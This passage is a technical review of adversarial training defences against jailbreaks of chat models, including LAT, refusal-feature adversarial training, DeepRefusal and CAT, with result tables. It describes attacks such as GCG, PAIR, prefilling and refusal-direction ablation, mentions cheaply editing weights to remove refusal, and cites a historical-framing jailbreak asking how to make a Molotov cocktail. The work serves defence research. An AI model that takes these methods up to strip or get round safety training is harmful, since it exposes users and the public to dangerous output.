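Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned two of Meta's chat models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their baseline was refusal training with the toward and away losses but no disturbance. The full method adds disturbances to the hidden layers and the token embeddings. They followed the continuous adversarial training (CAT) of Xhonneux and colleagues for the embeddings. They trained each version three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

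The evaluation used six attacks: direct harmful requests, PAIR, prefilling, GCG, AutoPrompt, and a many-shot prompt combined with a GCG suffix. AutoPrompt is an older search for adversarial tokens that, like GCG, uses the model's gradients. StrongReject, a judge based on GPT-4o, decided which answers counted as successful attacks.

The researchers used three measures to check whether the training made the model less useful. The first, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The second is a single-turn version of MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to open-ended questions. The third is the share of harmless requests the model answers. GPT-4 wrote these requests in the style of the harmful ones.

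These are the results for Llama 3. Attack success rates are in per cent, and MT-Bench is out of 100:

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training only | With untargeted disturbances | With targeted disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.9 |
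| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 61.3 |
| MT-Bench | 83.9 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 82.9 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

The targeted method has the lowest attack success rate, or ties for it, against every attack in the table. But refusal training alone accounts for much of the improvement over the original model, cutting GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9% and prefilling's from 48.8% to 13.5%. Only the reductions beyond those can be attributed to the disturbances.

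The targeted disturbances made the clearest difference against PAIR. Refusal training seems to have made the model slightly easier to attack this way, and adding them cut the attack success rate from 14.3% to 3.3%. The standard error across seeds is about one percentage point for each figure, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence is weaker for prefilling, where the rate fell by a further 6.7 points. That is about two and a half times the combined standard error, which isn't conclusive with only three runs of each method.

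Training with untargeted disturbances left the model more vulnerable to two attacks than refusal training alone. Prefilling succeeded on 37.5% of requests, nearly three times as often, and GCG's success rate also rose. The weak away term may be part of the reason. Refusal training gives the model practice at not continuing a harmful answer, and a disturbance that produces gibberish could take away much of that practice. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test this explanation.

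However, targeted training lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.5 points, compared with 0.2 points for training with untargeted disturbances. The model still answered 99.8% of the harmless requests, but the researchers counted refusals by searching for standard refusal phrases, so a refusal in unusual words or a vague, unhelpful answer would have counted as compliance. The 99.8% figure is therefore stronger evidence against widespread refusal than against a subtler loss of quality.

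### How much came from the hidden layers?

The full method disturbs both the embeddings and the hidden layers, so the Llama 3 results cannot separate the two effects. The Llama 2 experiment included R2D2 and a version that disturbed only the embeddings. The last row of its table gives the number of forward and backward passes during training, relative to refusal training alone.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training only | R2D2 | With embedding disturbance | With embedding and latent disturbances |
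|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 17.7 | 12.2 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Prefilling | 27.7 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| GCG | 16.8 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8 | 10.2 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 46.4 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 44.8 | 45.4 |
| MT-Bench | 63.3 | 63.2 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| Harmless requests answered | 97.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 94.4 | 96.2 |
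| Relative compute | – | 1 | 6,558 | 9 | 9 |

Going by these figures, the embedding disturbance accounted for most of the improvement. It lowered PAIR's success rate from 12.2% to 3.0%, and the latent disturbances lowered it by only another half a point, which is well within the variation between seeds. The further drop in prefilling's success rate is also too small to be sure of. The reduction in GCG's rate, from 1.9% to 0.7%, is somewhat more convincing.

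Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the attacks with HarmBench's judge, and the latent disturbances look much more valuable by that measure. PAIR succeeded on 17.7% of requests when training used only the embedding disturbance, and on 5.0% when it used both embedding and latent disturbances. GCG's success rate fell from 8.0% to 1.8%. Both differences are large compared with the standard errors. Prefilling's success rate hardly changed, from 14.6% to 12.2%.

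HarmBench's judge counts even poor attempts as successes, while StrongReject was designed to avoid counting failed attacks. The model with only the embedding disturbance may still have attempted many harmful answers that were too weak to count under StrongReject, and the latent disturbances may have stopped many of those attempts. Whether that matters depends on how worried a developer is about partial or clumsy answers. It could matter more for a more capable model, whose attempts are more likely to be useful.

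The jailbreak experiment had no version that perturbed only the hidden layers. It therefore shows what hidden-layer perturbations add to embedding perturbations on Llama 2, but not how well they would work alone. On Llama 3, all of the improvement over refusal training could in principle have come from perturbing the embeddings.

The comparison with R2D2 is the most direct evidence on whether developers need to collect attack texts. GCG succeeded on 0.7% of requests against both methods, although R2D2 trains on GCG suffixes and the full method never uses them. PAIR and prefilling, which neither method used in training, succeeded more often against R2D2. R2D2 was more resistant only to AutoPrompt, by 0.6 points, and it scored lower on all three measures of usefulness. At least for optimised suffixes on this model, a disturbance inside the network could replace the attack texts, and disturbing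 only the embeddings worked almost as well.

R2D2 probably did better against PAIR here than in HarmBench partly because of the starting model. All the methods in the table started from Llama 2 7B Chat, which already refused most attacks, rather than from a base model.

The full method needed about 730 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2. The practical difference is smaller because a graphics processor can carry out many passes in parallel, and GCG tests large numbers of candidate suffixes at once. The researchers found that the full method used about 36 times fewer processor-hours. Every run took less than 12 hours, on eight processors for R2D2 and on one for the others. Disturbing the hidden layers as well as the embeddings did not increase the number of passes, presumably because one backward pass provides the gradients for both.

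### Judges, attack types and a question about history

The success rates depend heavily on the judge. On the original Llama 3, PAIR's success rate was 8.9% according to StrongReject and 54.0% according to HarmBench's judge. After the full training, the two rates were 3.3% and 9.3%. The methods rank in much the same order under both judges, so comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than the rates.

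Even StrongReject may overcount successful attacks. After reading some of the answers, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the successes it reported might be false positives. The true success rates could therefore be lower than those in the tables, and grading errors could account for a difference as small as the one between 3.0% and 2.5%.

The six attacks tested are a fairly narrow selection for a method meant to cover unknown ones. Three use gradients to search for adversarial tokens. Only PAIR rewords the request in fluent language, so the evidence that the training protects against rewording comes from a single attack. The tests did not include human-written templates, translations or multi-turn conversations.

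The researchers also tried to jailbreak the trained Llama 3 model by hand. They succeeded, though they found it fairly difficult. In one successful prompt, the user claims to be learning about twentieth-century history at school and to have heard someone mention Molotov cocktails, then asks about their history and how a person makes one. Writing this prompt requires no special skill or access to the model's gradients.

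The relaxation argument doesn't rule out failures like this one. The historical framing may have moved the activations outside the region the adversary explored, or PGD may have missed failures inside that region. The prompt also mixes a harmless question with a harmful one, and the model may have answered because the loss on harmless conversations trains it to keep answering questions about history. One successful prompt isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

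Sheshadri and colleagues put the model online so that other people could try to break it, and described it as a demonstration of one technique rather than a product with every available defence. They also released its weights, along with those of three Llama 3 models trained with refusal training alone and three trained with LAT, so other researchers can repeat the comparison with different attacks.

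All the models in these experiments have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, and the results don't show whether the method would work as well on the much larger and more capable models released since. Applying it to a new model would also take some experimentation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the choice of dataset, layers and bound made a considerable difference, and that training was unstable unless they interleaved harmless examples and handled numerical errors carefully. Training also became unstable when they tried to combine LAT with R2D2, and they left that combination for later work.

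## How does training with the refusal feature removed work, and do all jailbreaks act on that feature?

The adversary in targeted LAT searches for a new disturbance for every request. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) skips the search and always removes one direction from the residual stream, which chat models seem to need in order to refuse. The method is based on the claim that very different jailbreaks all work by suppressing this direction. If that is true, a model that can refuse without the direction should resist all of them, including those nobody has written yet.

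### The refusal feature

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found the direction by comparing averages, as they describe in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

$$r^{l} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}} h^{l}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}} h^{l}(x)$$

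The refusal feature at layer $l$ is the vector $r^l$, which points from the average harmless request toward the average harmful one. The researchers computed a candidate for every layer and every template marker after the instruction, then kept the one that best switched refusal on and off on a validation set.

Refusal-feature ablation (RFA) removes the part of an activation $h$ that lies along the feature. If $\hat r$ is the feature scaled to length 1, the new activation is

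$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

Suppose the refusal feature is $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the activation is $h = (3, 1)$. The projection of the activation onto the feature is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$, so the part to remove is $2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08)$. Subtracting it leaves $(1.44, -1.08)$, which is at right angles to the feature because $0.6 \times 1.44 - 0.8 \times 1.08 = 0$. The subtraction doesn't change what the activation encodes in directions at right angles to the feature.

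Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal feature at every layer and token position in 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and all of them refused far fewer harmful instructions. Adding the feature at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because the poses could strain the body. Anyone who has a model's weights can make the removal permanent by editing the matrices that write to the residual stream, which costs less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

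Removing the refusal direction didn't always disable refusal. After the edit, Llama 2 7B with no system prompt gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests, but with its default system prompt it did so for only 22.6%. The researchers called it a refusal direction because of its effect, but said it might represent harm or danger instead.

### Training a model to refuse without it

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, turned this attack into a training method. The algorithm removes the feature from a harmful request's activations, and the model has to refuse anyway. For a harmful request $x$ with refusal $y$, and a harmless request $x_b$ with helpful answer $y_b$, the two losses are

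$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = -\,p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x,\ \text{feature removed})\big] \;-\; (1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y_b \mid x_b)\big]$$

Training minimises their sum. The ablation probability $p$ is 0.5, so the model practises refusing with and without the feature about equally often. The researchers also tried 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and found that 0.5 best balanced safety on plain requests with safety under attack. ReFAT needs only the request and a refusal, while targeted LAT also uses harmful answers.

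The feature moves as the weights change, so the algorithm keeps recalculating it:

```
every 4 steps:
    run 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests
    for each layer l:
        r[l] = mean(harmful activations) - mean(harmless activations)

at every step:
    with probability 0.5:
        remove r[l] from the activations of the harmful requests
    loss = -log P(refusal | harmful request)
           -log P(answer | harmless request)
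    update the weights
```

The feature is removed only during training, and only in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers. The removal looks like a plain subtraction of the feature in the published loss, but the accompanying explanation describes the projection shown above.

ReFAT needs no gradient search because the averages it uses require only forward passes. With 32 examples per step, the 64 extra requests every four steps add half a forward pass per example. This matches Yu and colleagues' count of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass for ReFAT, compared with 11 of each for LAT and CAT. R2D2 needs 2,566 forward passes and six backward passes. The researchers say R2D2 needs 1,700 times as many total passes as ReFAT, but that is the ratio of forward passes alone. Counting both kinds, the ratio is about 1,000.

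ReFAT also doesn't require choosing a perturbation bound, because the activation determines how much the algorithm removes. But its adversary is very narrow, since it removes the same direction from every request, while PGD can pick a different one for each. ReFAT's coverage of unknown jailbreaks therefore depends much more on whether they share a mechanism.

### Do jailbreaks remove the feature?

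The first evidence came from one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. Arditi and colleagues added the suffix to 128 harmful instructions and found that the activations at the last token had about as little of the refusal direction as those for harmless instructions. Random suffixes of the same length left the direction strong. With the adversarial suffix, the eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the direction attended to the suffix instead of the harmful instruction.

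Yu and colleagues looked for the same effect in four attacks (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human templates), using 400 HarmBench requests and three chat models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. For each attack, they took the prompts that had succeeded and measured how the attack shifted the average activation. They compared this shift with the reverse of the refusal feature using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The shifts from all four attacks aligned far better with the reversed refusal feature than with a control direction made from random halves of the data. The alignment appeared in the middle layers and was missing only in the earliest ones.

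The researchers then tried to undo the attacks by rerunning the successful jailbreaks with the component along the refusal feature set back to its average value for the original harmful requests. The success rates of all four attacks fell sharply. They concluded that ablating the refusal feature is a general mechanism that jailbreaks use.

These experiments are good evidence that jailbreaks usually suppress the feature, but weaker evidence that they do nothing else, because an average can hide a lot of variation. Suppose the feature points along the first coordinate, and one jailbreak shifts the activations by (−2, 3) and another by (−2, −3). Their average is (−2, 0), which lines up perfectly with removing the feature. But each jailbreak shifts the activations further along the second coordinate than along the first, and its cosine similarity with the direction that removes the feature is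 only 0.55.

Using only successful jailbreaks also favours the hypothesis. The model did not refuse in these cases, so its activations just before the reply would probably resemble those for other requests it accepts, however the attack worked. Failed attacks would make a useful comparison, because if they weakened the feature just as much, something else would have to explain why the others succeeded.

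The restoration test is stronger because it intervenes on the model. But if adding the feature can make a model refuse a question about yoga, restoring it might also stop a jailbreak that had worked in another way. Yu and colleagues checked for side effects and found that Llama 3's MT-Bench score fell from 7.24 to 7.07, so the model was evidently not refusing ordinary questions in large numbers. It is unclear how much this result shows, because their text attributes the scores to restoration while the table's labels refer to ablation.

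### How close is it to the worst case?

The researchers also argued that removing the feature approximates the worst disturbance an adversary could find. They measured this with a safety score, which compares the log-probabilities of a refusal and a compliant answer given the request's activations $H_x$:

$$z = \log P_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid H_x) - \log P_\theta(\text{compliance} \mid H_x)$$

The paper prints the safety score as the log-probability of refusal divided by that of compliance, but the argument requires the difference between them. If refusal has probability 0.95 and compliance 0.01, the difference is 4.55. If the probabilities change to 0.30 and 0.60, the difference falls to −0.69, as a safety score should, while the quotient rises from 0.01 to 2.36 because both logarithms are negative.

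For every HarmBench request that the model refused, Yu and colleagues added 100 vectors of length 1 to the residual stream, one at a time: the refusal feature and 99 random vectors. Refusal features from the last few layers ranked near the most damaging. But random vectors are a weak comparison in a space with thousands of dimensions. A fairer comparison would use a disturbance of the same length found by gradient search, as in LAT. The test shows that disturbing the refusal feature is harmful, but not how much worse an optimised disturbance would be.

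### ReFAT against the other defences

For the main comparison, Yu and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless conversations and 150 harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The last group came from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal. They attacked the trained models with 400 requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, and averaged the verdicts of three judges. These are the results for Llama 3 8B. Attack success rates and XSTest compliance are in per cent, and MT-Bench is out of 10:

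| Measure | Original model | Refusal training only | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 10.4 | 4.91 | 4.77 | 7.39 | 3.25 | 7.60 |
| GCG | 27.1 | 28.3 | 22.5 | 11.8 | 9.06 | 13.3 |
| PAIR | 29.9 | 29.1 | 19.4 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 11.5 |
| AutoDAN | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Human templates | 7.13 | 7.22 | 6.27 | 7.98 | 6.27 | 5.54 |
| Feature ablation | 53.3 | 50.8 | 43.9 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 10.4 |
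| MMLU | 65.9 | 65.0 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| MT-Bench | 7.24 | 6.85 | 6.66 | 6.94 | 6.54 | 6.98 |
| XSTest requests answered | 97.2 | 96.4 | 90.2 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 97.6 |

PAIR succeeded on 20.7% of requests against LAT and 11.5% against ReFAT, a difference of about 37 requests out of 400. GCG succeeded on about 17 fewer requests against LAT than against ReFAT. ReFAT kept slightly more of the model's general ability and took far less compute to train. Neither method used attack texts, so both offer some support for training on disturbances inside the model instead of a list of jailbreaks.

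The LAT column needs some caution because Yu and colleagues didn't have the resources to train LAT themselves, so they tested the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. That model had different training data, and its losses included an away term that ReFAT lacks. The other columns share a dataset, but the tuning was uneven. Yu and colleagues chose ReFAT's settings through a search but kept the published settings for R2D2 and CAT, because they found that small changes often made those methods much worse.

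ReFAT's largest advantage is against feature ablation, the attack it trains on. The 10.4% is therefore weak evidence about transfer, as was R2D2's resistance to GCG. An ordinary user also can't carry out this attack. The results for LAT and CAT are more interesting because both methods made GCG much less successful but left the model vulnerable to ablation. Apparently a model can resist suffixes without learning to refuse when the feature is gone. Perhaps LAT makes it harder for text to suppress the feature.

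ReFAT's advantage over refusal training was larger on the other two models. It cut GCG's success rate from 57.5% to 16.6% on Mistral 7B and from 54.7% to 11.6% on Gemma 7B. It cut PAIR's from 43.4% to 21.8% on Mistral and from 29.5% to 8.75% on Gemma. Human templates succeeded on 9.9% of requests against Gemma with both ReFAT and refusal training.

One result on Mistral casts some doubt on the claim that jailbreaks share the mechanism of removing the refusal feature. After ReFAT, AutoDAN succeeded on 28.5% of requests and feature ablation on 21.1%. If AutoDAN worked only by removing the feature, removing it directly should succeed at least as often. The test isn't quite decisive, because ablation resets the feature to its average for harmless requests and a jailbreak could push it lower. But the simplest explanation is that some AutoDAN prompts also work in another way.

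Some of the remaining failures suggest that language and register might also matter. In one, a GCG suffix on a request for web-attack code contained the word "italiano", and the ReFAT-trained Llama 3 apologised in Italian before supplying the code. In another, the suffix pushed the model into colloquial English, and it called the user "bro" as it began explaining how to exploit a server vulnerability. Yu and colleagues suspect that the feature covers such cases poorly because they calculated it from ordinary English instructions, and they recommend using a more varied set. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, also notes that the original evidence for a single refusal direction came from English.

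### One direction or several?

Averaging can produce only one direction for each layer and position. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others by gradient descent. They used three losses to find vectors that make the model answer harmful requests when removed, make it refuse harmless requests when added, and leave its responses to harmless requests unchanged when removed.

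They found whole families of such vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone with $N$ dimensions consists of every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the basis vectors $b_i$ are at right angles to each other and at least one $\lambda_i$ is positive. Every direction in the cone should control refusal. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The control became less reliable as they added dimensions, with more of the sampled directions having little effect, though larger models held up better.

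ReFAT's refusal feature is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. These averages do not differ along any direction at right angles to the feature, so averaging at the same layer and position cannot find such a direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found directions of this kind that nevertheless control refusal.

Two directions can be at right angles and still affect each other, because later layers mix them. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one such direction also weakened the other in later layers. The researchers therefore set a stricter condition, that removing one direction must leave the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately met it. Removing four or more of these together from Gemma 2 2B produced more harmful answers than removing the standard refusal feature did.

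A jailbreak made of text can act on a refusal direction other than the usual one. The researchers gave GCG an extra loss that rewarded suffixes for suppressing one such direction. The resulting suffixes weakened it considerably and succeeded on 36% of requests, similar to the rate for removing the direction itself. They may also have suppressed the usual feature, because GCG was still optimising for a compliant answer.

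These findings are compatible with the original ones, because one direction can be enough to switch refusal off even if others can too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) also found several directions. It calculated features for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two features was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet whichever feature was added, the model refused more harmful and harmless requests, in much the same proportions. The choice of feature mostly changed the style of the refusal.

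The categories of refusal separated more clearly when Joad and colleagues removed features. Ablating the safety feature sharply reduced refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were vague or impossible, or that treated it as a person. Jailbreaks mostly target refusals on safety grounds, so a single feature may approximate refusal better for ReFAT's purposes than it does in general.

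### Harmfulness and refusal

Yu and colleagues describe the refusal feature as a signal of how harmful a request is, which jailbreaks suppress to make the request look safe. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) disputes this description. It compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template marker before the reply. When the model accepted a harmful request, the activations at the first position resembled those for other harmful requests, while the activations at the second resembled those for accepted harmless requests. Harmfulness was thus easier to read from the end of the instruction, and refusal from the end of the template.

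To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different causal effects, they appended a question to a harmless instruction, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the instruction could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction, taken from the first position, tended to change the reply from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction, taken from the second position, generally left it at "No". If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have changed the reply too.

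Zhao and colleagues then scored successful jailbreaks on both measures. GCG suffixes and prompt templates generally lowered the refusal score, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Some persuasive paraphrases lowered the harmfulness score as well. A detector based on harmfulness alone caught every successful template on Llama 2 and Llama 3, but only 41.6% and 65.0% of the successful persuasive paraphrases.

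This may help explain why ReFAT works. When the algorithm removes the refusal feature, a signal of harmfulness remains in the activations, and the model can learn to refuse based on that signal. It also suggests a weakness, since persuasion that suppresses both the refusal feature and the harmfulness signal would leave the model with less evidence that a request is harmful. Yu and colleagues did not test persuasive paraphrases. The closest attack they used was PAIR, which succeeded less often against ReFAT than against any other defence on all three models, so their results show no sign of this weakness.

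### Removing the direction at random

A successor called DeepRefusal removes the direction from a changing selection of layers and tokens. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, calculate a single refusal direction before training and keep it fixed. At layer $l$ and position $t$, the activation becomes

$$h' = h - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,(\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. Any given layer and position therefore loses the direction a quarter of the time. The removal covers the answer as well as the request, and applies separately to the outputs of attention, the feed-forward blocks and the residual stream.

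The training data also include harmful answers that break off after 20 to 25 tokens, followed by a refusal. These are written examples of a prefilling attack, so DeepRefusal is partly a return to training on known jailbreaks. Xie and colleagues trained versions with each ingredient missing, which makes it possible to see what each contributes. These are attack success rates in per cent on Llama 3 8B:

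| Attack | Original model | Harmful openings only | Ablation only | DeepRefusal (both) | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human templates | 7.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| CodeAttack | 87.1 | 46.7 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 49.2 |
| GCG | 24.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Prefilling | 86.8 | 3.0 | 83.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Feature ablation | 92.5 | 77.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 91.0 |

CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, provides the best evidence here that ablation can work without attack texts. Neither the ablation nor the written examples included CodeAttack, yet ablation alone reduced its success rate from 87.1% to 5.2%. The written examples protected against prefilling, and ablation alone did almost nothing against it. GCG succeeded on half of the requests when either ablation or the written examples were missing, and on 2% when both were present. LAT also reduced GCG's success rate to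 2% and stopped prefilling, but CodeAttack still succeeded about half the time.

Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal reduces attack success rates by about 95% on average, with some exceptions. On Mistral 7B, CodeAttack still succeeded on 73.5% of requests after DeepRefusal training, compared with 86.5% before. On Llama 2 7B, an attack that recalculated the refusal direction from the trained model and removed it succeeded on 36.9% of requests.

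Keeping the direction fixed contradicts ReFAT's reasoning that the direction must be updated as the weights change. The researchers found that a recalculated direction was unstable and often stopped controlling refusal. In a variant that recalculated it as ReFAT does, feature ablation succeeded on 75.8% of requests, far above the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues report for ReFAT. Prefilling succeeded on 76.2%, almost as often as in the version with no harmful openings, so the variant may have differed in more than its choice of direction. The two papers don't establish which approach is better.

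DeepRefusal also directly tests whether training against the removal of one direction protects against the removal of others. Xie and colleagues attacked Llama 3 by removing two further directions, constructed with the method of Wollschläger and colleagues. These attacks succeeded on 90.6% and 46.8% of requests before training and on 0.0% afterwards. This is encouraging, but the researchers do not say whether they searched for new directions in the trained model, as a determined attacker would. They also tested harmful requests translated into Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam. Success rates on Llama 3 fell from between 20% and 30% to below 1% in every language, though translation was the only attack used in this test.

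Raising the ablation probability made the model more resistant to feature ablation, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. At a probability of 0.3, feature ablation still succeeded on 73.5% of harmful requests, and the model wrongly refused 23.5% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. At 0.5, the figures were 3.3% and 28.5%. At 1, the attack never succeeded, and the model refused 49.5% of those harmless requests.

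## Where should the disturbance go, and how strong should it be?

Training with the refusal feature removed sets the direction of the disturbance in advance. When an adversary searches for the disturbance, as in LAT, the developer has to decide which vectors the adversary may change and by how much. The simplest choice is to let it change only the token embeddings, as continuous adversarial training (CAT) does.

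### Disturbing only the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues designed CAT as a cheaper version of R2D2. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. The adversary adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in the request, and each of these vectors can be at most $\epsilon$ long. It searches in ten steps of the form

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)\big)$$

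Each step moves every number in the disturbance up or down by $\alpha$, whichever makes the harmful answer more likely. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} = -\tfrac12 \log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \tfrac12 \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log f_\theta(y_b \mid x_b)$$

The first two terms are the toward and away losses, and the third is ordinary fine-tuning on a harmless conversation $(x_b, y_b)$. There are seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

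R2D2's away loss is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the harmful answer, while CAT's is $\log p$. For a single token, the gradient with respect to the token's score is $p$ for R2D2's loss and $1-p$ for CAT's. If $p$ is 0.01, CAT's gradient is 99 times as large. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's loss and couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful, although targeted LAT uses that loss successfully.

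Because $\log p$ has no lower limit, training can keep reducing it by making the harmful answer ever less likely. In early runs this term tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. The researchers therefore set a cutoff, usually −5, below which the gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its normal size. If the loss is averaged over tokens, as is usual, −5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.7% per token.

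### Training on preferences instead

Continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO) uses the same disturbance but no harmless conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, $f_{\theta_0}$:

$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

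The quantity $h$ measures how much more the disturbed model favours the refusal than the original did without a disturbance. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2. Suppose the original gives the refusal a probability of 0.2 and the harmful answer 0.4, a ratio of 0.5. The target ratio under the disturbance is then $0.5 \times e^2$, or about 3.7. Exceeding the target also raises the loss, so training doesn't push the model toward ever stronger refusal.

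These are attack success rates in per cent on 40 HarmBench requests, with MT-Bench scores out of 10. The results table labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but the paper's text and settings describe CAT.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | none | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 8.14 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 7.39 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.53 |
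| Gemma 2B | none | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 5.76 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 4.64 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 4.58 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 6.74 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 5.81 |
| Zephyr 7B | none | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 7.28 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5.51 |
| | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 5.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | none | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 6.27 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6.04 |

GCG became much less successful on every model, although neither method trained on suffixes. Protection against PAIR's rewritten requests was far less reliable. CAT made no difference to PAIR's success rate on Phi-3 and little on Mistral, while CAPO stopped PAIR completely on Phi-3. The comparison with R2D2 is also less precise than it appears, because the paper's table gives PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 60% and its text gives 40%.

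Xhonneux and colleagues also ran the preference training without the disturbance. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3, a difference of one request in each case. CAPO's protection against suffixes therefore came from the disturbance.

Each search takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes, compared with 2,565 and 5 for R2D2, so a single R2D2 attack takes about 128 times as much computation. The researchers calculate that R2D2's whole training takes 299 times as much computation as CAPO's, and their totals give a ratio of about 708 for CAT. If R2D2 trained for 500 steps, as its developers report, the training ratios would be about 75 for CAPO and 177 for CAT.

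Even ten search steps may be more than necessary. On Gemma, CAPO with a single large step cut GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version, though it reduced general ability slightly more.

### Embeddings, one layer or several?

Several experiments compare disturbances at different depths, but not all of them change only the depth:

| Disturbances compared | Model and test | Result | Controlled? |
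|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings or layer 3 | DeBERTa, classifying injuries | Layer 3 slightly better | Yes |
| Embeddings or layer 4 | Llama 2 7B, unlearning harmful text | Layer 4 better | Yes |
| Embeddings, with or without four hidden layers | Llama 2 7B, jailbreaks | Gain small or large, depending on the judge | Yes |
| CAT or LAT | Three chat models, jailbreaks | Depends on the attack and model | No |

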